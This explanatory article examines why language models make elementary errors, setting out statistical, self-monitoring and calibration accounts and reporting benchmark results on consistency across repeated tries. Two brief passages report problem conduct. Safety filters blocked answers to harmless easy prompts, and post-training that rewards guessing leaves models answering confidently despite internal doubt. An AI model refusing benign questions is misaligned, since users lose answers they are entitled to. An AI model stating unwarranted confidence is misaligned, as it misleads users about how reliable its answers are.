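# Why language models make elementary errors: next-token statistics, missing error detection and poor calibration

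## Elementary errors, the three explanations and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They can write software and explain quantum mechanics, but they also make elementary errors. An elementary error is a wrong answer to a question that most adults answer correctly without special knowledge, or a plain contradiction. Researchers trace these errors to the statistics of the training text, to missing or unused error detection, or to confidence that does not match accuracy.

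*GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem*, an article from the United Nations University, describes an arithmetic slip. Its author asked GPT-5, running inside Microsoft 365, to solve 10.9 = x + 10.11. In one of the two modes the author tried, GPT-5 answered −0.21. The correct value is 0.79, and x would be negative only if 10.11 were larger than 10.9.

In January 2026, Landymore asked several AI products whether 2027 was next year (*Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 flatly said no, then contradicted itself by giving the date as 15 January 2026 and concluding that next year would be 2027. It then broke off and corrected itself.

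In 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears above search results, made an obvious factual error by giving the current year as 2024. According to BGR's *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* (2025), it cited a Wikipedia article whose first sentence had the right year. Android Authority (2025) first reported the fault on 28 May and found it fixed two days later.

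On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Yet in the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) still found top models failing some elementary tasks.

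### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, one layer at a time, and each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. The list that a model holds at one layer for one token is a hidden state. From the last hidden state at the top of the stack, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software draws one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the process as estimating the probability of a whole sequence, which by the ordinary rules of probability is the product of the single steps:

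P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because of sampling, a model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.97, it will pick a wrong token about three times in a hundred. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum about the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11, one user got different answers to an identical prompt, even with a setting meant to make the model always pick the most probable token.

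The order of writing also matters because, in ordinary generation, a model cannot change a token it has already written. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes how a model that is told to give its conclusion first commits to an answer before generating the reasoning that would inform it. Claude's reply about 2027 followed this order, giving the "no" before the date that refuted it. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, so the reasoning can inform the answer. In the forum thread, an added instruction to give both numbers the same decimal accuracy led the model to write 5.90 − 5.11 before giving the correct answer, 0.79.

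Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log P(actual next token). If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. This penalty favors true sentences only to the extent that they are common in the text. The product is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using examples of good answers or rewards for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Developers also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The forum user remarked that even the smallest GPT-5 model, at its lowest reasoning setting, solved the equation nearly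 every time.

### Probes and calibration

To test whether a model registers its own mistakes, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. They collect many of the model's answers, label each as right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the label from the hidden states behind the answer. If the probe also works on questions that weren't in its training data, the hidden states contain an error signal, meaning something that differs reliably between right and wrong answers. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this signal, which may have no effect on what the model writes.

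Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers, 80% of them are right. Researchers can measure confidence by reading the token probabilities, asking the model to state a percentage, or sampling many answers and counting how often they agree. Token probabilities alone can mislead, because "0.79" and "x equals 0.79" are different strings with the same meaning. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes confidence, the probability that one specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers.

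A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding its wrong answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its scores lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, reducing errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

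### Three explanations

According to the statistical account, a system pretrained mainly to predict Internet text will lean towards likely text even when the task has a single right answer and likelihood should not matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out this account in *Embers of Autoregression* and named three quantities that should affect accuracy: how common the task is, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, and how probable the question is. They expected the answer's probability to matter more than the question's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fitting a model to the distribution of language produces errors, whether or not the model works word by word, and would do so even if the training text contained none.

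The self-monitoring account concerns what happens once a model has started to give a wrong answer. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe a loop of two processes, taken from the psychology of human thought: monitoring, which registers that an answer may be wrong, and control, which responds by checking, changing or withholding it. A model might lack the error signal that monitoring needs, or have it and fail to act on it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims that language models "lack metacognition entirely", which looks too strong, because Claude interrupted itself over 2027 and Liu and colleagues report conflicting studies, some of which find behaviour that resembles self-monitoring. A sceptic could reply that "wait" is simply a likely word after a contradiction, so the self-correction alone does not show whether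 anything inside the model registered the error.

On the calibration account, wrong answers get through because the model's confidence is inaccurate, or because its confidence is accurate but does not decide whether it answers. The second case deserves more attention than it usually gets. A model's token probabilities could give it good reason for doubt, and it could still answer flatly because post-training rewarded it for answering. Yona and colleagues accordingly reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model delivers without suitable qualification. Hu and colleagues apply the account most broadly, treating a confident miscount of the letters in "strawberry", a story full of stereotypes and a thousand tokens of reasoning about 2 + 3 as forms of miscalibration. This breadth makes the account less explanatory, as they concede when they call their framework "diagnostic rather than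 causal". Finding that a model was overconfident about a sum describes the error more fully but does not explain why the model produced the wrong digit.

### Making an error and failing to catch it

These accounts often appear as rival answers to one question, and that is a mistake. Why a wrong answer arises is one matter and why nothing catches it is another. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) calls producing a correct answer and monitoring its correctness "different problems requiring different interventions". The arithmetic is simple:

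errors that reach the user = errors made × share not caught

If a model makes ten errors in a thousand answers and catches eight, its user sees two. The user of a model that makes two errors and catches none also sees two, so counting wrong final answers cannot distinguish the models.

Landymore's small test illustrates the difference. Gemini 3 answered the question about 2027 correctly. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave the wrong answer before catching the error. Google's AI Overview made the same error and extended it into a false calendar, in which 2028 came next and 2027 the year after. The test had too few queries to rank the products, but it shows that systems can make the same error and differ in what they output next.

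The statistical account mainly explains why models make errors, while the self-monitoring and calibration accounts mainly explain why models fail to catch them. Kalai and colleagues similarly trace the origin of errors to pretraining and their persistence to tests that reward guessing. But by "persistence" they mean that a habit of confident guessing survives months of post-training, whereas monitoring happens during a single answer.

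### What each explanation predicts

If the statistical account is right, models should make more errors on less probable text. Researchers can test this by holding the difficulty of a task fixed and varying only how common the task or its answer is. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it correctly answered 622.4. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The second calculation is no harder, but people rarely write it down. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same team's follow-up on OpenAI's first reasoning model, found the same pattern in the remaining errors, despite much higher accuracy on many of the tests.

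Errors unrelated to how common the text is would be evidence against this account, at least as a complete explanation of errors. Addition may provide examples. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, examined leading models of 2025 and attributed more than half of each model's addition errors to misaligned digits or mishandled carries. These look like faults in a procedure rather than a preference for familiar numbers.

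The self-monitoring account predicts that models will fail to notice or repair errors they could recognise. A model cannot catch a mistake about a fact it has never encountered, so testing the account requires separate evidence that the model can recognise the error. The model might reject the same wrong answer when a user presents it in a fresh conversation, or a probe might identify the answer as wrong from the hidden states while the model is writing it. If neither happens, the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Yona and colleagues suspect that the internal signal is often too weak to separate true answers from false ones, but they concentrate on obscure facts, such as which American television station first showed a particular Canadian series. Elementary questions are a more promising case for the account, because a model that gets a sum right on most attempts clearly has some means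 of solving it.

The calibration account predicts that models will give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. Researchers can test this by counting how many of the answers a model gave at 90% confidence were right. A share well below 90% supports the account, as does evidence that a model answered without a hedge when its internal confidence was low. The account would not explain errors that a model made at low confidence and clearly marked as doubtful, because that doubt would have been warranted.

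All three predictions can hold for the same error, such as a negative answer to the earlier example, 10.9 = x + 10.11. In software version numbers and chapter headings, 10.11 comes after 10.9, and such text might well make a negative answer likely. The model might then have a usable error signal that nothing acts on, and post-training might have trained it to answer briskly and without qualification. Each step would depend on the one before it, and none would make another explanation false. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) likewise treats several explanations of false statements as complementary, though it divides them differently, and notes that they have different implications for what developers can achieve.

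The disagreement is therefore about how much each factor contributes and which repair would help most. Fixing one factor may not fix another. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten openly available models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly, before answering them. Their results suggest that such training may not give models a general ability to detect errors they make confidently. A developer could therefore improve a model's calibration and still leave its most confident errors undetected.

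## How often current models fail easy questions, and why benchmark scores hide it

Developers usually report a model's performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, as the percentage it answered correctly. Even when the best models all score above 95% and easy questions look solved, the percentage doesn't show whether a model that gets a question right today will get it right tomorrow, or after someone changes a number in it. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure both.

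### Choosing questions that models fail

The team began with failures that people had shared on X and Reddit, sorted them into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or reversing a string of letters, and wrote new questions for each skill. Every question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also had to fail the question at least once in four tries. The team then wrote variants of each of these seed questions, changing a name, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture but not the logic or the difficulty. They kept a variant only if at least one model in a slightly larger group failed it too.

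Four people tried each seed with pen and paper, and the team dropped any seed that fewer than three of them solved. An audit for ambiguous pictures and faulty answer keys then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families, which suggests that simple questions with only one defensible answer are hard to write. The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one seed and three variants. More than half of the prompts include an image. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

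People also get some of these questions wrong. On the seeds that survived, a single unaided adult was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. Nobody gave people the same question repeatedly or tested them on the variants, so the models' consistency scores can't be compared with human ones.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on every prompt six times, without search or other tools. From the six results they computed two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries is right. Pass^k is the probability that all k are right. If a model was right on c of its n tries, and C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

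pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model gets five of six tries right, its pass@1, the usual headline score, is 83%. Any four of the six tries must include a right answer, so its pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four tries contain only right answers, so its pass^4 is 33%.

The measures for a whole family use sixteen tries, four for each prompt. Family pass@4 is the probability that at least one of the sixteen is right. Family pass^4, the product of the four prompts' pass^4 scores, is the probability that all sixteen are. Family pass@4 is a very low bar, and the top five models reach 100% on it. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the ranking, reaches 98.8%.

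The table gives the scores of five of the models. The last column gives each model's calculated score on sixteen tries, assuming every try fails independently at the model's single-try rate.

| Model | One try (pass@1) | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) | All sixteen (family pass^4) | All sixteen, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
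| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models score between 96% and 98% on one try but average 85.8% when all sixteen tries must succeed. Small gaps between models also widen. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 on family pass^4. Anthropic's safety filters account for a few points of that gap, because blocked answers count as failures even though the model made no mistake.

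### Random slips and repeated failures

Much of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its tries fail independently, its chance of getting four out of four is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, and its chance of getting sixteen out of sixteen is 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. A low score on family pass^4 is therefore not evidence of a weakness beyond what the single-try score measures.

The models score much higher than they would if their failures were independent. Gemini 4 Neon would be expected to score 59%, but it scores 85.8%. This can happen only if its failures cluster on the same prompts, because ten failures on one prompt spoil only one family instead of the ten they can spoil when spread across ten prompts.

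GPT-6.2 Astra is the extreme case. Giving it four chances instead of one raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. If its failures were independent, the score would have risen above 99.99%. It fails about eleven of the 544 prompts (2%) nearly every time and gets nearly all the others right every time. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, has many consistent failures and many occasional ones. It gains more than ten points from the extra chances but still fails about one prompt in seven on all four. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half comes from prompts it failed only some of the time.

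Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate consistent from random error with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. For a task scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, on which a model succeeds with probability p, the formula becomes

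1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

A model that always fails has an error of 1, all of it bias. A model that succeeds nine times in ten has an error of 0.10, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance.

Hägele and colleagues asked several models the same questions at least 30 times each and computed how much of the error was variance. In Qwen3, a family of openly available models in several sizes, the larger models made fewer and more consistent errors on the easier questions of a general-knowledge test. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be more random, though the trend was noisy. The study classed questions as easier if the largest model reasoned only briefly before answering, so many of them are too hard for a child. Still, the pattern is similar to that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which now fails few easy questions and mostly repeats the same failures.

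The distinction matters in practice because combining several answers from a model reduces only its random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of graduate-level science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. A model that errs at random 3% of the time would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time if it took a majority vote among three tries. Repeated errors remain, and they mislead anyone who judges a model's confidence by how often its answers agree, since a model that gives the same wrong answer six times out of six looks certain.

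### One bad variant in a family

Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the twelve best models fails anywhere in a family of four prompts, it usually fails on only one and solves the other three on all six tries. This is true of 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, depending on the model. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 is 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if failures on the four prompts were independent. If the model failed because it lacked a skill, it should fail most of a family, since all four prompts require the same skill.

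Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail. They base this partly on the near-perfect family pass@4 scores, but those are weak evidence because one right answer in sixteen could be a lucky guess when the answer is a small number. The perfect scores on the three sibling questions are much better evidence.

Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed tries, while the other three prompts together accounted for 11. Something in that variant's picture or wording misleads models from three competing companies. The answer key could be wrong, since people tested only the seeds. But the family passed a manual check, and when Claude Fable 5.2 audited the failures, it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly right. Still, two or three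 wrong keys would matter for a model that misses about eleven prompts.

Researchers had already seen much larger swings in older models. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle about a girl named Alice, who has a certain number of brothers and sisters. The model must say how many sisters one of her brothers has, which is the number of Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. The team gave GPT-4 four versions of the puzzle, differing only in the two numbers, 60 times each. It was almost always right on one version and almost never right on another, whether or not the prompt told it to think carefully.

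The team then checked whether the models lacked some basic skill by keeping Alice's family and changing the question. One control question asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original puzzle. The swings mostly vanished on these questions, so the models could read the numbers, add them and work out that Alice was a girl. On the low-scoring versions of the original puzzle, the most common answer was wrong, so majority voting would have selected it. Nezhurina and colleagues interpret these results as a failure to recognise the same structure when the details change. A preference for familiar combinations of numbers might also produce the swings, and four versions of one puzzle are too few to tell which explanation is right.

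The tested models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about models in use now. The study's findings about benchmarks are more useful. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 97.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems but 58.8% on a version of the puzzle with friends in place of siblings. A smaller model trained on its output scored 94.3% on the mathematics problems and 0.3% on the puzzle.

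Leaked questions may partly explain such contrasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the puzzle became public, solved the original nearly every time but did far worse on a close variant that the researchers had not yet published. They reproduced this pattern by training a small open model on examples of the original. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts private to prevent such leaks.

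### What the wrong answers look like

In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of wrong answers come from misperceiving an image, usually by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. These errors bear less directly on the three explanations. If a model misses one of four mugs in a picture, it has no correct count for likely text to override, and nothing to check its answer against. People found these questions the easiest, and models tended to score lower on the types of question where people scored higher.

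On text-only questions, the nine best models score between 83% and 97% when an answer must be correct on all sixteen tries. GPT-6.2 Astra reaches 98.3% on the mathematical and symbolic families, which include simple sums, sorting and spelling tasks. The strongest models now rarely make elementary errors in plain text, even on questions written to provoke them.

The remaining errors include examples relevant to each account. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered riddle or accepted a false premise, much as the statistical account would predict. In another 132 cases, nearly all from the smallest models, the model made a mistake in a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, it worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer, which is the sort of lapse the self-monitoring account describes.

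The evidence on confidence is weaker. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody counted how often the same models hedge when they are right, so we can't tell whether the doubt was well placed. The test's grader marks each final answer right or wrong and gives no credit for doubt, a practice that Kalai and colleagues blame for training models to guess. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, labelled the cause of each failure and whether the model hedged. A second model, from Google, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases but found less hedging, with 26% rather than 39% for Anthropic's models.

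### What more reasoning repairs

Developers let users set how much a model reasons before it answers, and Kelly and colleagues compared low and high settings. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 28.5 points for following strict instructions, 19.6 for arithmetic and 1.9 for counting objects in a picture. Even a little reasoning often helps a lot. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at the low setting and 44.7% at the high one. A few models, including Gemini 4 Neon, gained nothing from the higher setting.

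GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of prompts in at least one of four attempts (pass@4) at both the low and high reasoning settings. The share it solved in all four attempts (pass^4) rose from 90.7% at the low setting to 97.5% at the high setting. This suggests that longer reasoning made the model reliable on prompts it already solved some of the time, but did almost nothing for those it always missed.

Hägele and colleagues report that the longer a model reasoned, the more random its errors were. They mostly compared questions on which a model happened to reason for longer with those on which it reasoned less, or longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When they raised the reasoning setting itself, the random share of the error fell slightly for every model but one.

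### From the test to everyday use

These percentages are very probably higher than they would be for a random sample of easy questions, because each seed and each variant was included in the test after some model had failed it. This selection is less unfair to the ranked models than it may seem, since none of them was on the panels of models used to choose the questions, and 16 of the 18 were released after the writing had ended. Even so, the percentages aren't everyday error rates, and the test is more useful for studying the kinds of mistakes models make than for estimating their frequency.

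The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. But some presented outdated facts as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout. In a handful of cases a chatbot answered the same question inconsistently, as a model with a low pass^k does on a benchmark. The chatbots did worse on disputed material. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, even after it had published its own articles on them.

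Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports much higher error rates. About 30% of chatbot answers about the news contained at least one factual error, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. But these questions are not elementary, and a news answer makes many claims. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is about 26%.

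## How next-token statistics pull models towards wrong answers

When a model fails one easy question on every try but solves very similar ones, something about the question probably favours a particular wrong answer. Bad luck in sampling is a poor explanation. On the statistical account, the model favours that answer because it is probable as a piece of text. McCoy and colleagues arrived at this idea by asking what task training had fitted the models for. Training fitted them to continue Internet text, which can cause errors when people use them to count and sort.

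### How a common answer beats a correct one

The argument starts from Bayes' rule, the theorem for combining evidence with prior expectation. A model needs the output that is most probable given the input. Bayes' rule says that

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the likelihood, or how well the output fits the input. The second is the prior, the probability of the output as text before anyone has asked a question.

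When a task has only one right answer, the prior should not affect the result. For example, the rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, wrapping around at the end, so only "Stay here!" encodes to "Fgnl urer!". Every wrong decoding has a likelihood of zero, and multiplying zero by a large prior still gives zero. But a trained model only estimates the likelihood. If its estimate for a wrong decoding is slightly above zero, the prior affects the result again.

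A phrase's prior probability can outweigh its fit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer is a rare phrase with a prior of 1 in a million, and the model estimates its fit at 0.9. A wrong answer fits badly, at 0.02, but is a common phrase with a prior of 1 in 10,000. Multiplying prior by fit gives the wrong answer a score more than twice as high.

correct: 0.000001 × 0.9 = 0.0000009

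wrong: 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002

If there are no other candidates, the wrong answer takes 2/2.9, or about 69%, of the probability. Software that always picks the most probable answer would get this question wrong every time, and a majority vote over many samples would usually be wrong too. With a better estimate of the fit, 0.001 instead of 0.02, the wrong answer would get only 10% of the probability. The account therefore predicts errors where common text favours a wrong answer and the model is also unsure of the task.

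McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem that training poses, and they expect any system that solves this problem approximately to show the same tendencies. They don't claim that a model multiplies these two numbers internally.

Three predictions follow from this argument. The probability of the answer should affect accuracy because a model is nearly always somewhat uncertain, so the prior influences which answer it gives. Rare tasks should be harder because the model saw few examples in training of how their inputs relate to their outputs. Rare inputs should affect accuracy less often because a model that has learned a procedure can usually apply it to unfamiliar words.

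### Likely and unlikely answers

To test the first prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less probable versions of each. They first replaced some words with others of the same length, so "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They disguised the sentences in various ways and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models of 2023, to recover them. A person working through the letters or words one by one would have no particular reason to do worse on the strange sentences, but GPT-4 did much worse on them in most tasks. The last row of the table comes from a similar test with common and rare words as the answers.

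| Task for GPT-4 | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Turn Pig Latin back into English | 83% | 28% |
| Put a reversed sentence in the right order | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

These figures are now out of date, but the wrong answers are still good evidence about the cause. In a further test, the team changed one word in each sentence, so that one correctly decoded message contained the phrase "a bridge of their owl". GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl", "others" instead of "otters", and "big" instead of "beige" in "beige responsibility". Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. If they had only been making random letter errors, their mistakes would have been spread over many misspellings and odd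 words.

With a shift of 10, which people rarely use, GPT-4 could barely decode messages, and some of its answers were famous lines unrelated to the message. One began with "To be or not to be" and another with the quick brown fox. Bayes' rule also predicts this, because when every candidate fits about equally badly, the prior determines which one is most probable.

Some errors replace a common word with a rarer one. When GPT-4 decoded a message with a shift of 2, it wrote "decryption" instead of the correct and much more common word "decision". McCoy and colleagues think the instructions, which were about ciphers, made related words more likely in the answer. This would still be an influence of word statistics, but it would come from the prompt rather than from how common the answer is in general.

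Counting is closer to an everyday task. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29. People write "30" much more often than "29". Longer lists are also harder to count, so McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with rarer ones no more than two away, keeping the average length the same. The models still did much better on the common numbers.

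### Rare tasks and rare inputs

Results on shift ciphers supported the second prediction. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 2% with a shift of 2 and 76% with a shift of 3. Difficulty can't easily explain this pattern. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear often in writing about ciphers, because 1 is the usual textbook example and Julius Caesar used 3, but a shift of 2 is rarely mentioned.

Sorting tasks control better for difficulty. GPT-4 correctly put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, a phrase about 150 times rarer in a large public collection of web text. The difficulty of reversing an order probably doesn't explain this gap, because GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which people mention about equally often.

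Some results fit this account less well. Rot-13 is by far the most common cipher in the web collection, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's training data, which may contain a different mix of documents. In another test, GPT-4 applied the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula more accurately when the prompt named the two temperature scales. The account predicts this because people nearly always use the formula for temperatures. But adding a sentence that only described the task as returning an answer based on an input also helped a lot, even though McCoy and colleagues could find no new information in it.

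As predicted, the rarity of the input mattered less, with the large exception of birthdays. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. No procedure turns a name into a birthday, so the date must have been in the model's training data.

Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison of the effects of inputs and outputs, because encoding and decoding are the same operation (a second shift of 13 restores the original text). GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21%. It did better when it had to write English than when it had to write gibberish, which suggests that the probability of the text a model writes affects its accuracy more than the probability of the text it reads.

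*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, covered more companies' models by adding Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer clearly affected every model on every task compared, except Claude 3 forming acronyms and Gemini 1.0 decoding ciphers, where Gemini got nothing right. Claude 3 also decoded some rare cipher shifts well, so it had probably learned something closer to a general method.

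None of these experiments changed the training text to see whether the errors changed with it, so they show only a correlation between frequency and errors. The controls for length and difficulty make that link fairly convincing.

### Puzzles with a changed detail

The same reasoning applies to questions that resemble a familiar one but have a different answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may go wrong when asked which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. Most text that compares the two materials treats lead as heavier, so a model that follows this pattern will answer "lead", even though both weigh a pound. They give this as a possible example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model was trained on and the questions it is asked in use, but don't report testing it.

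The trick question is famous, so next-token statistics could also pull a model towards its usual answer when that answer is wrong. If someone asks about two pounds of feathers and one pound of lead, the most familiar continuation is that they weigh the same. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that models in 2026 still make some mistakes of this kind, though these account for a small share of the failures.

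Whole tasks can also have a familiar version. Wu and colleagues, cited by McCoy and colleagues, asked models what a piece of Python code would do if the language numbered list items from one instead of zero. Models reliably did worse under the changed rule, although it is no more complicated and the prompt stated it.

Memory of the original may not explain every failure on an altered puzzle. In the Alice puzzle, for example, models did well on some pairs of numbers, but nobody has shown that those pairs were the common ones.

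### Letters hidden inside tokens

The letter-counting errors had a different cause, at least in part. A model receives the word DEEPSEEK as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight separate letters. To count the letters, it needs to have learned separately which ones each token contains, such as the two Es and a P in EEP.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which was released without the reasoning training used in later models, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. They told it to reply with just the number if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and never the correct answer, 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, sometimes answering 6 or 7.

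DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, answered correctly. In the passage that Kalai and colleagues quote, it spelled out D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K and compared each letter with D in turn. Writing the letters out gave each one its own token, so the model no longer had to extract them from larger tokens and count them in the same step.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task than V3, assuming the two had similar training data. They think unfamiliar questions are a smaller part of the problem, since reasoning models count letters reliably. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt told V3 to reply with only a number, while R1 could work through the letters before replying. V3 might have counted correctly if the prompt had asked it to spell the word first.

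Language models can spell words that they receive as single tokens. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 such words, the models got 99.8% and 99.9% right. The difficulty in counting letters therefore lies in using the spelling without writing it out, which limits how much of the error next-token statistics can explain. Common numbers may influence which wrong count a model gives, and people presumably ask more often about letters that occur two or three times than about letters that occur once. But these patterns would have much less influence on a model with direct access to the letters, because it would be less uncertain about the count.

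### From o1 to current models

If training on text causes the pull, training on something else might weaken it. OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, by rewarding it for solving problems with a chain of thought. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview version of o1 on some of the same tasks.

o1 was far better overall, but on shift ciphers its accuracy still ran from 92% for the most likely answers down to 47% for the least likely. That gap is no narrower than GPT-4's. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported its length, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks where they varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to write more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

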